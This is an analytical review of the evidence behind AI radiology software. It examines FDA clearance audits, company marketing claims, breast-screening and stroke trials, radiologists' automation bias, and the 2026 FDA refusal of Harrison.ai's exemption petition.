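|---|---|
| Study design | 246 (48.7%) |
| Sensitivity | 183 (36.2%) |
| Specificity | 176 (34.9%) |
| AUC | 82 (16.2%) |
| Data by sex | 145 (28.7%) |
| Data by age | 117 (23.2%) |

Of the 246 studies with a stated design, 193 were retrospective and only 12 were randomised.

Some of these gaps are harmless. Software that organises a worklist may not need a clinical study, as Windecker and colleagues acknowledge, and sensitivity does not apply to software that sharpens MRI scans. But a hospital choosing between two products that detect cancer needs these figures and often cannot find them on the FDA's website.

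Recalls are also more common among devices with missing evidence. In Windecker's data, companies had recalled 2.6% of the devices with a published study and 7.5% of the rest. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) likewise found more recalls among devices with missing study information. Hardware may explain part of the difference, because companies had recalled 12.1% of the products that combine software with hardware and only 2.1% of those that are purely software. If products with hardware also tend to have fewer published clinical studies, missing evidence and recalls would be linked even if testing had no effect on recalls.

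Loganathan, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *Current state of Food and Drug Administration-approved artificial intelligence/machine learning medical devices*, reviewed 1,016 devices, a count they date to both December 2024 and May 2025. Fewer than 20% cited prospective data. Windecker's team identified a prospective design for 53 of 903 devices, or about 6%, so the true share may be well below 20%. Loganathan and colleagues also criticise companies for revealing little about their algorithms. This matters less to a buyer than the lack of prospective data, because knowing that a product uses a convolutional neural network does not show how accurate it is.

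*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial. Three of those trials had a main endpoint that matters directly to patients, such as death or serious illness. In radiology, 3 of 1,059 devices had a linked trial of any kind.

The title is stronger than the method supports. The team collected trial registrations from links on the FDA's summary pages, so it would usually miss a trial that began after clearance. Reader studies on archived images also often have no trial registration, which may be why the share of devices with a linked trial was so much lower in radiology than in cardiology, where it was 9.5%. The audit is good evidence that companies rarely need a patient-outcome trial to get cleared, but poor evidence of how many radiology products have been through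 an accuracy study, and it probably undercounts the outcome trials too.

None of these three audits counts readers or examines confidence intervals. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* (2026), which covers products approved in Japan, comes closer by listing the number of readers and cases for each product. Five of the listed studies had 10 to 44 readers and 60 to 354 cases, and readers in all five did significantly better with the software. The review gives separate results by type of reader for four of these studies. It gives none by patient age or sex, scanner manufacturer or hospital.

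The main results for those five products have P values but no confidence intervals, though readers can sometimes estimate an interval from the P value. One product raised an accuracy score, similar to the AUC, from 0.714 to 0.771 (P < 0.001). A gain of 0.057 with that P value implies a 95% confidence interval no wider than about 0.02 to 0.09.

The best-known count for Europe is in *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (2021), which looked for scientific papers on 100 products with a CE mark. It found no peer-reviewed evidence for 64 of them, according to *Tempering Expectations on the Medical Artificial Intelligence Revolution*. The figure is too old to describe today's market, but the lack of evidence was a serious problem at the time for buyers, who mostly had no public summaries to use instead.

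### Weak testing or weak reporting

Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu (2025) reviewed radiology clearances in *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* and concluded that gaps in device testing make clinical oversight necessary. Diab and Lotter (2025) object to drawing conclusions about testing from public documents in *Rigor and transparency in FDA authorization of AI-enabled medical devices*. They distinguish how rigorously a company tested its product from how much of the testing outsiders can see, and argue that critics who find a thin summary may be mistaking poor disclosure for poor testing.

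Carey's *U.S. FDA may need to clarify SaMD validation standards* describes a radiology journal paper whose authors argue, in part, that the FDA has expectations it has never written down. In their experience, the FDA expects test data from several hospitals that played no part in training the model, and from patients who resemble the intended population. They also suspect that nearly all AI products that measure something have been tested on real patients' images, even where the summary does not mention it.

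They place study designs on a "rigor spectrum" that runs from nonclinical to prospective testing, and match designs to types of device. With the usual American designs filled in, the spectrum looks roughly like this:

| Design, least rigorous first | What it can show | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on phantoms (artificial test objects) | The software measures a known object correctly | Allowed in some cases for software that measures |
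| Standalone test on archived patient images | How often the algorithm is right | CADt, software that measures |
| Reader study on archived images | Whether readers do better with the software | CADe, CADx, CADe/x |
| Prospective study | How the software performs on new patients | Software that interprets images without a doctor, mostly outside radiology |

Triage products are normally cleared without a reader study, but a CADe product without one needs an explanation, such as a close match to its predicate. An audit that combines the two types does not show which products lack the expected evidence. The spectrum ranks studies only by type of design, so a prospective study with 10 cancers may reveal less about sensitivity than a reader study with 200.

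Software that cleans up or reconstructs scans is hard to evaluate because it produces a new image, and standard image-quality scores can miss lost detail, as they did in the FDA team's study of MRI reconstruction. Diab and Lotter want the FDA to require reader studies for all AI of this kind. They also want it to stop accepting phantom tests alone for AI that takes measurements, and to require prospective studies for software that interprets images by itself. To improve transparency, they recommend a mandatory reporting checklist for 510(k) summaries and a performance database run by a third party.

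Their distinction is sound, and it explains some of Windecker's numbers well. The 180 devices with no clear answer and the 259 studies with no stated design mainly reflect poor reporting. The distinction is less helpful in explaining the 218 explicit statements that there was no clinical study, although some of those companies may have tested on archived images without calling it a clinical study.

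The evidence for rigorous unpublished testing is mostly the word of two people who have developed FDA-cleared products. They know things that outside auditors don't, but they also have some interest in the answer. Outsiders cannot check how typical their experience is without the unpublished documents. For a hospital, it makes little practical difference whether good evidence is unpublished or doesn't exist. Diab and Lotter also find that transparency declines as companies modify a device and submit new 510(k)s, so the version a hospital buys may have less public documentation than the original.

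### Marketing that goes beyond the clearance

When the official summary is thin, buyers have to rely more on advertising. Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs (2023), in *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence*, compared clearance summaries with marketing for 119 devices cleared between November 2021 and March 2022. They classed 15 as discrepant because the company advertised AI that neither the clearance summary nor the FDA's list of AI devices mentioned. For another eight, the company used words such as "smart" that suggested AI.

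The reported share of devices whose marketing went beyond their clearance is about one in five. But for 52 of the 119 devices, neither the summary nor the advertising mentioned AI, so a mismatch was hardly possible. Excluding them raises the share to 23 of 67, or about a third. In radiology, the marketing went beyond the clearance for 13 of 51 devices.

One of the discrepant products was NovaGuide 2, an ultrasound system that measures blood flow in the brain. Its maker advertised "cutting-edge AI", while the clearance summary mentioned only an algorithm. The product may well contain AI that the company never described as such to the FDA. Clark and colleagues checked whether companies used the term "AI" consistently, not whether advertised accuracy figures were true, and they say they did not mean to suggest that the products were unsafe.

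An accuracy claim can mislead without going beyond the clearance at all, if the company picks the right number from a perfectly good study.

### A dental clearance, number by number

In September 2023 the FDA cleared Overjet Periapical Radiolucency Assist (K231678), a CADe product for concurrent reading. The software outlines dark areas around the roots of teeth on dental X-rays, which can be a sign of infection.

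Overjet's summary, which Innolitics reproduces, describes a fully crossed study that follows the FDA's guidance closely. Nineteen US dentists read 379 images with and without the software, four weeks apart. About half the images (190) had at least one lesion according to a consensus of three root-canal specialists. The main endpoint was the AUC.

| Measure | Change with the software | 95% interval |
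|---|---|---|
| AUC, by image | +0.048 | 0.030 to 0.066 |
| Sensitivity, by image | +13.6 points | 11.0 to 16.5 |
| Sensitivity, by lesion | +16.2 points | 12.5 to 19.4 |
| Specificity, by image | −7.1 points | −9.9 to −4.2 |

Specificity fell from 83.2% to 76.1%, which the company called a slight decrease. This means dentists raised false alarms on 16.8% of the healthy images without the software and 23.9% with it, an increase of more than two-fifths. The higher AUC suggests that the dentists also became better at telling healthy images from the others, and were not just flagging more images overall.

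In the study, each dentist on average correctly flagged about 26 more images with a lesion and wrongly flagged about 13 more without one. The gains outnumbered the errors partly because half the images had lesions. If only 100 of 1,000 images had one, the same changes in rates would mean about 14 more lesion images caught and 64 more false alarms. Whether that is still worthwhile depends on what the dentist does next, because an unnecessary root canal is much worse for the patient than a second look.

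The rule for CADe requires better reader performance and sets no limit on the loss of specificity, so the AUC result was enough to meet it. China's guideline would have required a non-inferiority test on specificity if sensitivity had been the main endpoint. This product would have passed that test by 0.1 points with the 10-point margin in the guideline's worked example, but failed it with a five-point margin.

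An advertisement could truthfully state that dentists' sensitivity for individual lesions rose by 16.2 percentage points in a 19-reader study, and even include the confidence interval, without mentioning that false alarms also rose. A claim that dentists found "16% more lesions" would probably be wrong, because the relative gain depends on how many they found unaided, which the summary does not give. If they had found 60% unaided, a rise of 16.2 points would be 27% more.

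The algorithm alone flagged 88% of the images that had a lesion but found only 66.4% of the individual lesions. A company could advertise either figure as the algorithm's sensitivity.

Even this fairly detailed summary contains an obvious misprint, giving the algorithm's specificity as 8.2% with an interval of 81.0% to 84.7%. The average across four makes of X-ray sensor is about 84%, while Innolitics' overview gives 82.2%. The overview also counts 1,147 images in the standalone test by adding 763 and 384, but the 763 probably already include the 384, since the other 379 would be the images from the reader study.

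### What DeepHealth published

In September 2026 the imaging company DeepHealth announced the clearance of Chest XRay, CADe software that marks lung nodules, consolidation, and abnormalities in the centre of the chest and the space around the lungs. DeepHealth built it on a foundation model trained broadly on chest X-rays. Hall (2026), in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, reports the company's statement that the software is one of the first cleared products of this kind, but gives no reader count, case count or accuracy figure.

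*FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reports that a European version using the same model analyses more than 2.8 million examinations a year. This figure shows that hospitals use the model but doesn't measure its accuracy. Even with broad training, the model still needs to be tested on enough patients for each of the four kinds of finding.

DeepHealth makes CADe software, so it had to satisfy the FDA that readers improve with it, and it may have an excellent study. A radiologist cannot tell from the coverage whether it does, which is the situation Diab and Lotter describe.

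DeepHealth has disclosed more about other products. A footnote in a May notice about its prostate software (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes a study with 12 readers and 250 cases and adds "Data on File". For its breast ultrasound software, AuntMinnie's *DeepHealth lands FDA nod for breast ultrasound AI software* relays three results: more than 98% accuracy in locating lesions, an 8% improvement in sensitivity for cancer, and 37% less reading time. *DeepHealth Receives FDA 510(k) Clearance for AI-Driven Breast Ultrasound Automation* (Pennic, 2026) adds that 16 radiologists took part. AuntMinnie's notice gives no figure for specificity, so it doesn't show whether the gain in sensitivity came with more false alarms, as it did for Overjet. It is also unclear whether the 8% is absolute or relative. A starting sensitivity of 80%, for example, could have risen to either 88% or 86.4%.

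Innolitics lists better figures for a competing chest X-ray detector, apparently Qure.ai's qXR-Detect. Readers' AUC rose from 0.847 to 0.872, a gain of about 0.025. On a measure that also requires the reader to mark the right place, the gain was 0.061. Both measures are legitimate, but a buyer's impression of how much the software helps will depend on which one they see. In its announcement, *Qure.ai nets six new indications cleared by the FDA*, the company described the results of its two studies as "good performance".

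### Questions that decide what a claim is worth

In an advertisement, "reliable" can mean sensitivity, agreement with a specialist, or giving the same result twice for the same patient. None of Overjet's published figures measures the last of these. Once the company has said which measure it means, the answers to five more questions determine how informative the figure is.

| Question | Why it matters | Overjet's published answer |
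|---|---|---|
| Which comparator? | Beating a fixed goal does not show that readers improve | The same dentists without the software |
| Which readers? | Beginners may gain more than specialists | 19 licensed US dentists, experience not given |
| Which cases? | Obvious lesions make any product look good | 379 images, half with a lesion, method of selection not given |
| Which interval? | It may cover new cases but not new readers | Given for all four changes, without the method |
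| Which subgroup? | An average can hide a weak group | By make of sensor for the algorithm alone, not by age, sex or dentist's experience |

Comparisons with "radiologists" deserve the most suspicion, because showing that a device matches them requires a margin chosen in advance and enough readers to represent the profession. The confidence interval is the detail most often missing from press notices. Without it, an eight-point gain in a study of 16 readers could be well supported or close to zero.

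Subgroup results are most useful to a clinic that knows which equipment it owns. Overjet's algorithm had a specificity of 89.1% on images from Schick sensors and 79.3% on images from Gendex sensors, so it raised false alarms on about one in nine healthy Schick images and one in five healthy Gendex images. The gap may be partly due to chance, because it compares the best and worst of four small groups. A practice with Gendex sensors would still be wise to ask Overjet for more data before relying on the average specificity.

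## Trials in clinical practice, 2021 to 2026

Most clearance studies end with a reader's decision on an archived image. Since 2021, researchers have also tested current software on women attending routine breast screening, mainly in European programmes where two radiologists read every mammogram. Researchers designed the largest studies to show non-inferiority, because the practical question in these programmes is whether software can take over some of the second radiologist's work.

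### Replacing one of two radiologists in Stockholm

ScreenTrustCAD covered 55,581 women at one Stockholm hospital between April 2021 and June 2022 (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*). Two radiologists and Lunit's Insight MMG software read each mammogram independently. If any of the three flagged it as abnormal, two radiologists discussed the case with the software's output in front of them and decided whether to recall the woman. The team recorded which readers had flagged each case, so they could work out what each combination of readers would have found.

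| Initial readers | Cancers found | Ratio to two radiologists (95% interval) | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 | – | 1,629 |
| One radiologist and the software | 261 | 1.04 (1.00 to 1.09) | 1,556 |
| The software alone | 246 | 0.98 (0.93 to 1.04) | 861 |
| Two radiologists and the software | 269 | 1.08 (1.04 to 1.11) | 1,716 |

The non-inferiority margin was relative and allowed one radiologist with the software to find up to 15% fewer cancers than two radiologists. Two radiologists found 4.5 cancers per 1,000 women, so the margin allowed a loss of 0.67 per 1,000, or about 37 of the 250 cancers. The team chose 15% because an earlier study had found that much difference in sensitivity between the best and worst quarters of radiologists. The margin was generous, but the result would also have met a stricter one, since the interval starts at 1.00.

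In the "software alone" strategy, radiologists still decided whom to recall. But if a hospital adopted this strategy, no radiologist would see the 94% of mammograms that the software classified as normal.

The design's one serious limitation is that every woman went through the same process, so there is no comparison group for later outcomes. When the software alone flagged a cancer, doctors treated it, so nobody can tell whether it would otherwise have caused symptoms before the next screening.

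### Why interval cancers matter

An interval cancer is one that appears after a clear screening result and before the next screening. Interval cancers make up about 30% of cancers in screened women, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, and have a relatively poor prognosis. Screening is meant to prevent them by finding the disease earlier.

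An AUC cannot show whether software will reduce interval cancers, because the extra cancers that raise it may be slow-growing ones that could safely have waited for the next screening round. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that the newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, compared with 87.1% for the older one. For interval cancers, the figures were 44.5% and 45.0%. The newer version would look better on a test set of screen-detected cancers, but these results give no reason to expect that using it would lead to fewer interval cancers than using the older one.

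Better reading also has limits. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and saw signs of cancer in only 37 (31%).

Interval cancers take a long time to count, because researchers have to wait about two years after each woman's screening and then for the cancer registries to be updated. They are also rare, at fewer than two per 1,000 women in the largest randomised trial. If two screening methods have the same true interval cancer rate, a trial needs about 470 interval cancers in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out a 20% increase. At the rate seen in the largest trial, this means more than 260,000 women per group.

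### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading supported by ScreenPoint Medical's Transpara software. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. For scores of 8 and above, radiologists could display marks on suspicious areas after first looking at the mammogram without them.

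*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) reported a safety check on the first 80,000 women in the trial. The performance goal was for AI-supported reading to find more than 3 cancers per 1,000 women. It found 6.1, compared with 5.1 for standard reading. The goal was very lenient, because AI-supported reading could have found about 40% fewer cancers than standard reading and still met it.

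*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports results from the full trial. Radiologists detected 338 cancers with the software and 262 without it, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women. The number of false alarms was almost the same, at 772 and 765, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings with the software.

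The main endpoint was the rate of interval cancers, with a relative margin of 20%. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. A margin of 20% on the rate without AI allowed about 0.35 extra interval cancers per 1,000 women. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial met its margin because the upper limit was below 1.20.

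It did so narrowly. The rates correspond to 82 and 93 interval cancers, and two more in the software group would have raised the upper limit to 1.21. The planners expected 100,000 women to give the trial at least 80% power. At the rate they observed, it had that much power only if the software truly cut interval cancers by almost a quarter. If the software made no difference, the trial's chance of success was about one in four.

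Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) reported that the software reduced interval cancers by 12%. The data are compatible with a change between a 35% reduction and an 18% increase. The trial therefore does not show that interval cancers fell, but it does support the claim that they rose by no more than a fifth, which is valuable given the reduction in workload.

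The evidence that the software finds more cancer is stronger. Sensitivity was 80.5% with it and 73.8% without it (P = 0.031), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. With the software, radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening but prevented at most 11 interval cancers. Counting both kinds, the software group had 420 known cancers and the control group had 355. Randomised groups of this size should have nearly the same amount of disease, so the control group probably had similar cancers, undiagnosed, to match many of the extra 65. Some will appear at later screenings, and some might never have caused harm. Encouragingly, 53 of the 76 extra cancers found at screening were invasive, and the software did not increase detection of low-grade in situ disease, the kind least likely to progress. Data from the next screening round would help show how many of the extra cancers were simply found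 earlier and how many would never have caused harm.

All the reading took place at one unit, with one make of mammography machine and 16 mostly experienced radiologists, so other programmes could get different results.

### Germany's PRAIM study

PRAIM was much larger and more varied, with 461,818 women, 12 sites and 119 radiologists, but it was not randomised. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use software from the company Vara (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). The software tagged more than half of the mammograms as normal. If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the software had classified it as highly suspicious, an alert prompted them to look again.

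The margin was a relative loss of 10% in cancers found, or 0.57 per 1,000 women. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with the software and 5.7 without it, a gain of 17.6% (interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate, which had its own margin of 10%, was 37.4 per 1,000 with the software and 38.3 without it.

These figures depend heavily on statistical adjustment. Some radiologists used Vara's viewer to read the mammograms tagged as normal and then switched to other software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. The original analysis plan could not correct for this, so the team replaced it with one that weighted examinations by who had read them and whether Vara's software had tagged them as normal. Before adjustment, the detection rate was 6.4 with Vara's software and 6.0 without it, a gain of only 8%, and the recall rate was 16% higher with Vara's software.

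Eisemann and colleagues tested their method on a placebo intervention, which should have had no effect. The estimated effect was 0.8%, but its interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the test cannot rule out a bias more than half as large as the reported benefit.

The extra cancers were also less reassuring than those in MASAI because a larger share were in situ. Detection of in situ cancer rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, and detection of invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2, though the invasive increase could be due to chance. Eisemann and colleagues planned to report interval cancers after two to three years of follow-up.

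| Study | Endpoint | Relative margin | Margin per 1,000 women | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenTrustCAD | Cancers found at screening | 15% fewer | 0.67 fewer | 4% more (0% to 9% more) |
| MASAI | Interval cancers | 20% more | 0.35 more | 12% fewer (35% fewer to 18% more) |
| PRAIM | Cancers found at screening | 10% fewer | 0.57 fewer | 17.6% more (5.7% to 30.8% more) |

MASAI's margin is the widest as a percentage but the smallest in cancers per 1,000 women, because interval cancers are much rarer than cancers found at screening.

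### Chest X-rays and stroke

The LungIMPACT trial in England tested whether moving suspicious chest X-rays to the front of the queue speeds up lung cancer diagnosis. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports an analysis of 93,326 X-rays requested by family doctors at five NHS trusts. Qure.ai's qXR prioritised X-rays on randomly chosen days and not on the others.

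| Median time from X-ray | Prioritisation on | Prioritisation off |
|---|---|---|
| To the report | 34.1 hours | 47.0 hours |
| To a CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |

Reports came faster, but neither of the other differences was significant. The trial ruled out a reduction of more than about 7% in the time to a CT scan. Saving 13 hours on the report makes little difference when patients wait weeks for the steps that follow. Woznitza and colleagues advise services like these not to install the prioritisation feature. Radiologists had the software's marks whether or not prioritisation was switched on that day, so the trial did not test whether the marks help them find cancer.

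Triage software has a better chance of helping in stroke care, where minutes matter. In *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied Viz.ai's software at four Houston hospitals. The hospitals switched it on one after another, in a largely random order, so each could be compared with its own earlier results and with hospitals not yet using the software. Among 243 patients who had a clot removed, the time from arrival to the start of the procedure fell by 11.2 minutes.

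The Houston trial is the closest to a direct check on a clearance study. In Viz.ai's submission to the FDA for ContaCT, alerts went out 51 minutes sooner than in ordinary care. In Houston, the time from the first scan to treatment fell by only 9.8 minutes. The hospitals were different and the trial excluded patients transferred from elsewhere, but the gap shows that an earlier alert does not bring treatment forward by the same amount.

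Saving 11 minutes may still be worthwhile, since it would give each patient about 47 more days of healthy life at the rate the FDA cited, 4.2 days per minute. The trial found no difference in patients' ability to live independently, but it was far too small to detect a benefit of that size. Deaths fell from 31% to 13%, a drop too large for 11 minutes to explain. The comparison of deaths was unadjusted, and patients in the software group were treated later in the trial on average, so other improvements in care may have contributed.

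Cheng and Shroff (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-augmented decision-making failed to show non-inferiority*, summarise a trial in which software helped doctors choose which patients needed coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. The result did not meet the non-inferiority margin, so the trial could not rule out an unacceptable loss, but this does not prove that the software made decisions worse.

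### How radiologists respond to the output

Collab-CXR is a public dataset from an experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, in which radiologists judged archived chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) reanalysed the results for all 227 radiologists and 324 patients. The reference standard was the average opinion of five experts. Accuracy across 15 kinds of finding was 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it, or about one fewer mistake per 190 judgements. This measure may understate the benefit, because if most findings are absent from most X-rays, catching more of the rare ones barely changes overall accuracy.

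Individual radiologists also differed from the average. Feiyang Yu and colleagues had analysed 140 radiologists in 2024 and found that performance without AI did not consistently predict who would benefit. Martin also considered calibration, or how closely a radiologist's confidence matches their accuracy. Someone who is right 90% of the time and 90% confident on average is well calibrated. Less accurate radiologists gained more from AI than others with similar calibration, and better calibrated radiologists gained more than others with similar accuracy.

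In Martin's model, a radiologist whose accuracy is one standard deviation below average and whose calibration is one above would gain about 1.7 percentage points, while one with the opposite profile would lose about 0.7. The calibration result is less secure than the accuracy result. It narrowly misses significance when all radiologists are weighted equally (P = 0.054) and is not significant with another common measure of calibration (P = 0.24). Still, a company that recruits less accurate readers for its study can probably expect a larger gain.

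Automation bias, the tendency to accept wrong advice from software, is a particular danger when the software calls an image normal. PRAIM's published counts allow a rough check for this bias, because the software assessed every mammogram but only some radiologists saw its results.

| Mammograms tagged as normal | Radiologists could see the tag | Neither radiologist used the software |
|---|---|---|
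| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Women recalled | 1,905 (12.3 per 1,000) | 1,162 (10.8 per 1,000) |
| Cancers found | 20 (0.13 per 1,000) | 25 (0.23 per 1,000) |

The software wrongly tagged all 45 of these cancers as normal. Radiologists found them at little more than half the rate when at least one of the two radiologists could see the tag than when neither could (ratio 0.55, interval roughly 0.31 to 1.00), which is consistent with automation bias. Radiologists with the software spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms tagged as normal, compared with 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert.

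The recall rates are evidence against automation bias, however, because radiologists who trusted the tag too much should have recalled fewer of these women. The groups were not randomised, and 45 cancers is a small number. Even if automation bias caused the whole difference, it would account for about 16 missed cancers. In the same group, radiologists found 204 cancers after accepting an alert, though the second radiologist might have caught some of those anyway.

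Radiologists can also be too sceptical of the software. In ScreenTrustCAD, it flagged 1,898 women whom neither radiologist had flagged. The radiologists who discussed these cases recalled 87 of the women (5%), of whom 19 had cancer. They recalled 40% of the women whom at least one radiologist had flagged. Cancer was more common among recalled women if only the software had flagged them (22%) than if a radiologist had (15%), as *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, also reports. Knowing that two colleagues had seen nothing may have led the radiologists to dismiss the software's finding too readily. But most of the 1,898 flags were probably false, and only follow-up can show how many cancers the radiologists dismissed.

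LungIMPACT had a similar group of 53 patients with lung cancer. The software had flagged something on their X-rays, but the reports were normal. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days for patients whose X-rays were both flagged by the software and reported as abnormal. The software may have flagged something unrelated to the cancer, such as an enlarged heart, so these were not necessarily missed cancers.

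### Do the trials bear out the reader studies?

A direct test would measure how much one product helps radiologists in a reader study, then measure the same gain in a clinic. None of the three breast-screening studies did this. They compared the software with a second radiologist or added it to double reading, whereas most reader studies compare a single radiologist's readings with and without it. None had a group of women screened by a single radiologist without software, the usual arrangement in the United States. Their gains in cancer detection therefore cannot confirm a gain in AUC from an American reader study, even for the same product.

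ScreenTrustCAD's results can be compared with a forecast from archived images. Before the trial, the team set the software's threshold using 6,625 examinations from two Stockholm hospitals, including the one where the trial took place. They expected one radiologist with the software to find 2% more cancers than two radiologists. The trial's main result was a 4% gain, although the figure in the paper's discussion section is 6%. An earlier study of archived images had found that the software alone would detect fewer cancers than two radiologists, but in the trial it was non-inferior.

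Studies of archived screening exams can underestimate the software's accuracy. Nobody recalled the women whom only the software would have flagged, so some of its correct detections may count as false alarms. Fully crossed reader studies with a sound reference standard avoid this problem, but the laboratory effect can still bias them, and the trials did not measure the size of that effect for current software.

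## Premarket testing, later monitoring and generative AI, 2025 to 2026

Clinical trials can reveal problems that a reader study misses, but their results often arrive years after hospitals could have started using the software. One response is to require less evidence before sale and more afterwards. Harrison.ai proposed a version of this to the FDA in October 2025. The FDA refused, and less than five months later it asked the public whether a related approach might suit generative AI.

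### What Harrison.ai asked for

The company filed its petition on 22 October 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. The company wanted the FDA to let experienced makers of CADe, CADx, CADe/x and CADt software sell new products without a new 510(k). Under the terms the FDA published, one clearance for CADe, CADx or CADe/x would have covered later products of all three types. A CADt product would have needed an earlier CADt clearance. A company with clearance for software that marks lung nodules on chest X-rays could therefore have released software that scores breast lesions on MRI without a new FDA review.

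In return, makers would have had to monitor performance after sale, let hospitals export the software's results, and include the instructions for use in the software. They could have sold the software only to sites with a training programme, and only for use by people able to interpret the images without it.

The existing special controls would have stayed in force, so a CADe maker would still have needed test results showing that readers improved, but the FDA would not have checked them before the product went on sale.

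Harrison.ai argued in *Harrison.ai Submits FDA Petition to Increase US Access to Innovative Radiology AI* that the delays and costs of repeated 510(k)s leave Americans with less access to AI than people in other countries. The FDA can grant an exemption only if it finds that a 510(k) is not necessary to assure safety and effectiveness. One factor it considers is whether users would readily notice a harmful change in the device before it hurt anyone. By law, the petition would have succeeded automatically if the FDA had not responded within 180 days, or by about 20 April 2026.

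### The radiologists and the think tank

The American College of Radiology (2026), whose members include more than 40,000 physicians and medical physicists, neither endorsed nor opposed the petition. Its members doubted that one clearance proves a company is competent at everything, and feared that the FDA could not keep up with a rush of new products. They also noted that radiology practices receive no dedicated payment for checking and monitoring AI, so small practices would have to rely on manufacturers' claims.

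If the FDA did grant an exemption, the college wanted the earlier clearance to match the new product more closely. Experience with chest CT could count towards abdominal CT, but experience with chest X-rays should not count towards chest CT. Clearance of a narrow neural network should not cover a product built on a general-purpose foundation model, unless the new product did a similarly specific task. The college also wanted a public replacement for the 510(k) summaries that exempt products would no longer have.

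Another of the college's conditions was that makers and hospitals join an independent national registry. The college has an interest in this condition, because it runs such a registry, Assess-AI, and named it as an example. Still, the statistical case for pooling data is strong. A practice that screens 10,000 women a year might see 50 cancers. If sensitivity fell from a known 90% to 85%, one year of data would show a statistically significant drop only about 20% of the time, even if the practice eventually learned of every cancer. A year of pooled data from 20 such practices would almost always show it.

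The college's most surprising suggestion was that the FDA could consider replacing the requirement that software improve reader performance with standalone criteria, provided that only people qualified to read images on their own may use the software. That restriction does not justify the change, because a qualified radiologist can still ignore a correct mark or accept a wrong one, as the English breast-screening study showed.

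The National Center for Health Research, a think tank that evaluates medical products, opposed any broad exemption for software that influences diagnosis or triage. In *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices* (2026), it argued that accuracy on archived images does not show that patients benefit, and that performance can change with a hospital's scanners and patients. It wanted any exemption to require testing at several sites, enforceable monitoring and, for tools that affect clinical decisions, prospective evidence of better outcomes.

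It cited Fenton's and Lehman's studies of early mammography software as a warning. But that software had gone through premarket approval, the FDA's most stringent route, so its history also shows how little premarket review can guarantee. The demand for outcome evidence goes well beyond what the FDA asks for in most 510(k)s, so it is a better argument for making the 510(k) stricter than for keeping it as it is.

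### The refusal of 1 April 2026

Carey reported that the FDA received more than 45 comments, most of them opposed, and rejected the petition in a 16-page letter. Harrison.ai counted 48 comments and wrote in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* that commenters broadly agreed that the United States lags behind other countries. Both accounts can be true, since a commenter could believe this and still oppose the petition.

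For evidence, the FDA looked at every 510(k) it had cleared under one CAD product code over several years. It had put all of them on hold during review, always at least partly because of deficiencies in the performance testing or its results. Many of the companies already had a CAD product on the market, which is the experience that Harrison.ai wanted to count.

This is good evidence that experience does not prevent deficient submissions, but weaker evidence that patients would have been harmed. A hold might mean that the software failed in an important subgroup, or that the company left out a confidence interval it could supply in a week. The FDA eventually cleared all of these products, and Carey's account does not give the number of submissions or how many companies had to change the software itself. The 100% hold rate may also reflect unwritten FDA expectations, which some developers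 had already complained about. If so, clearer guidance would fix part of the problem.

The second reason is the strongest. Harrison.ai had argued that radiologists can readily spot a harmful change by looking at the images. The FDA answered that a radiologist often cannot tell a true positive from a false one on a mammogram without a biopsy. A false negative is even harder to notice, because the cancer may not appear for a year or two. When the radiologist and the software disagree, the disagreement alone does not show which is wrong. Monitoring can still work if someone later links the software's output to biopsies and cancer registries, but by then the errors have already harmed patients.

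The FDA also argued that skill in one task may not carry over to another. A team that can collect X-rays with confirmed fractures may not know how to choose a reference standard for a brain bleed, or how a false alarm affects a stroke team's work. A clearance may not even show that the company has experience with the process behind its own product, since it may, for example, have bought the product from another company. This objection is convincing against an exemption that would have let a CADe clearance cover CADx. It would be much weaker against the college's narrower version, which is limited to the same type of device, the same kind of scan and a related part of the body.

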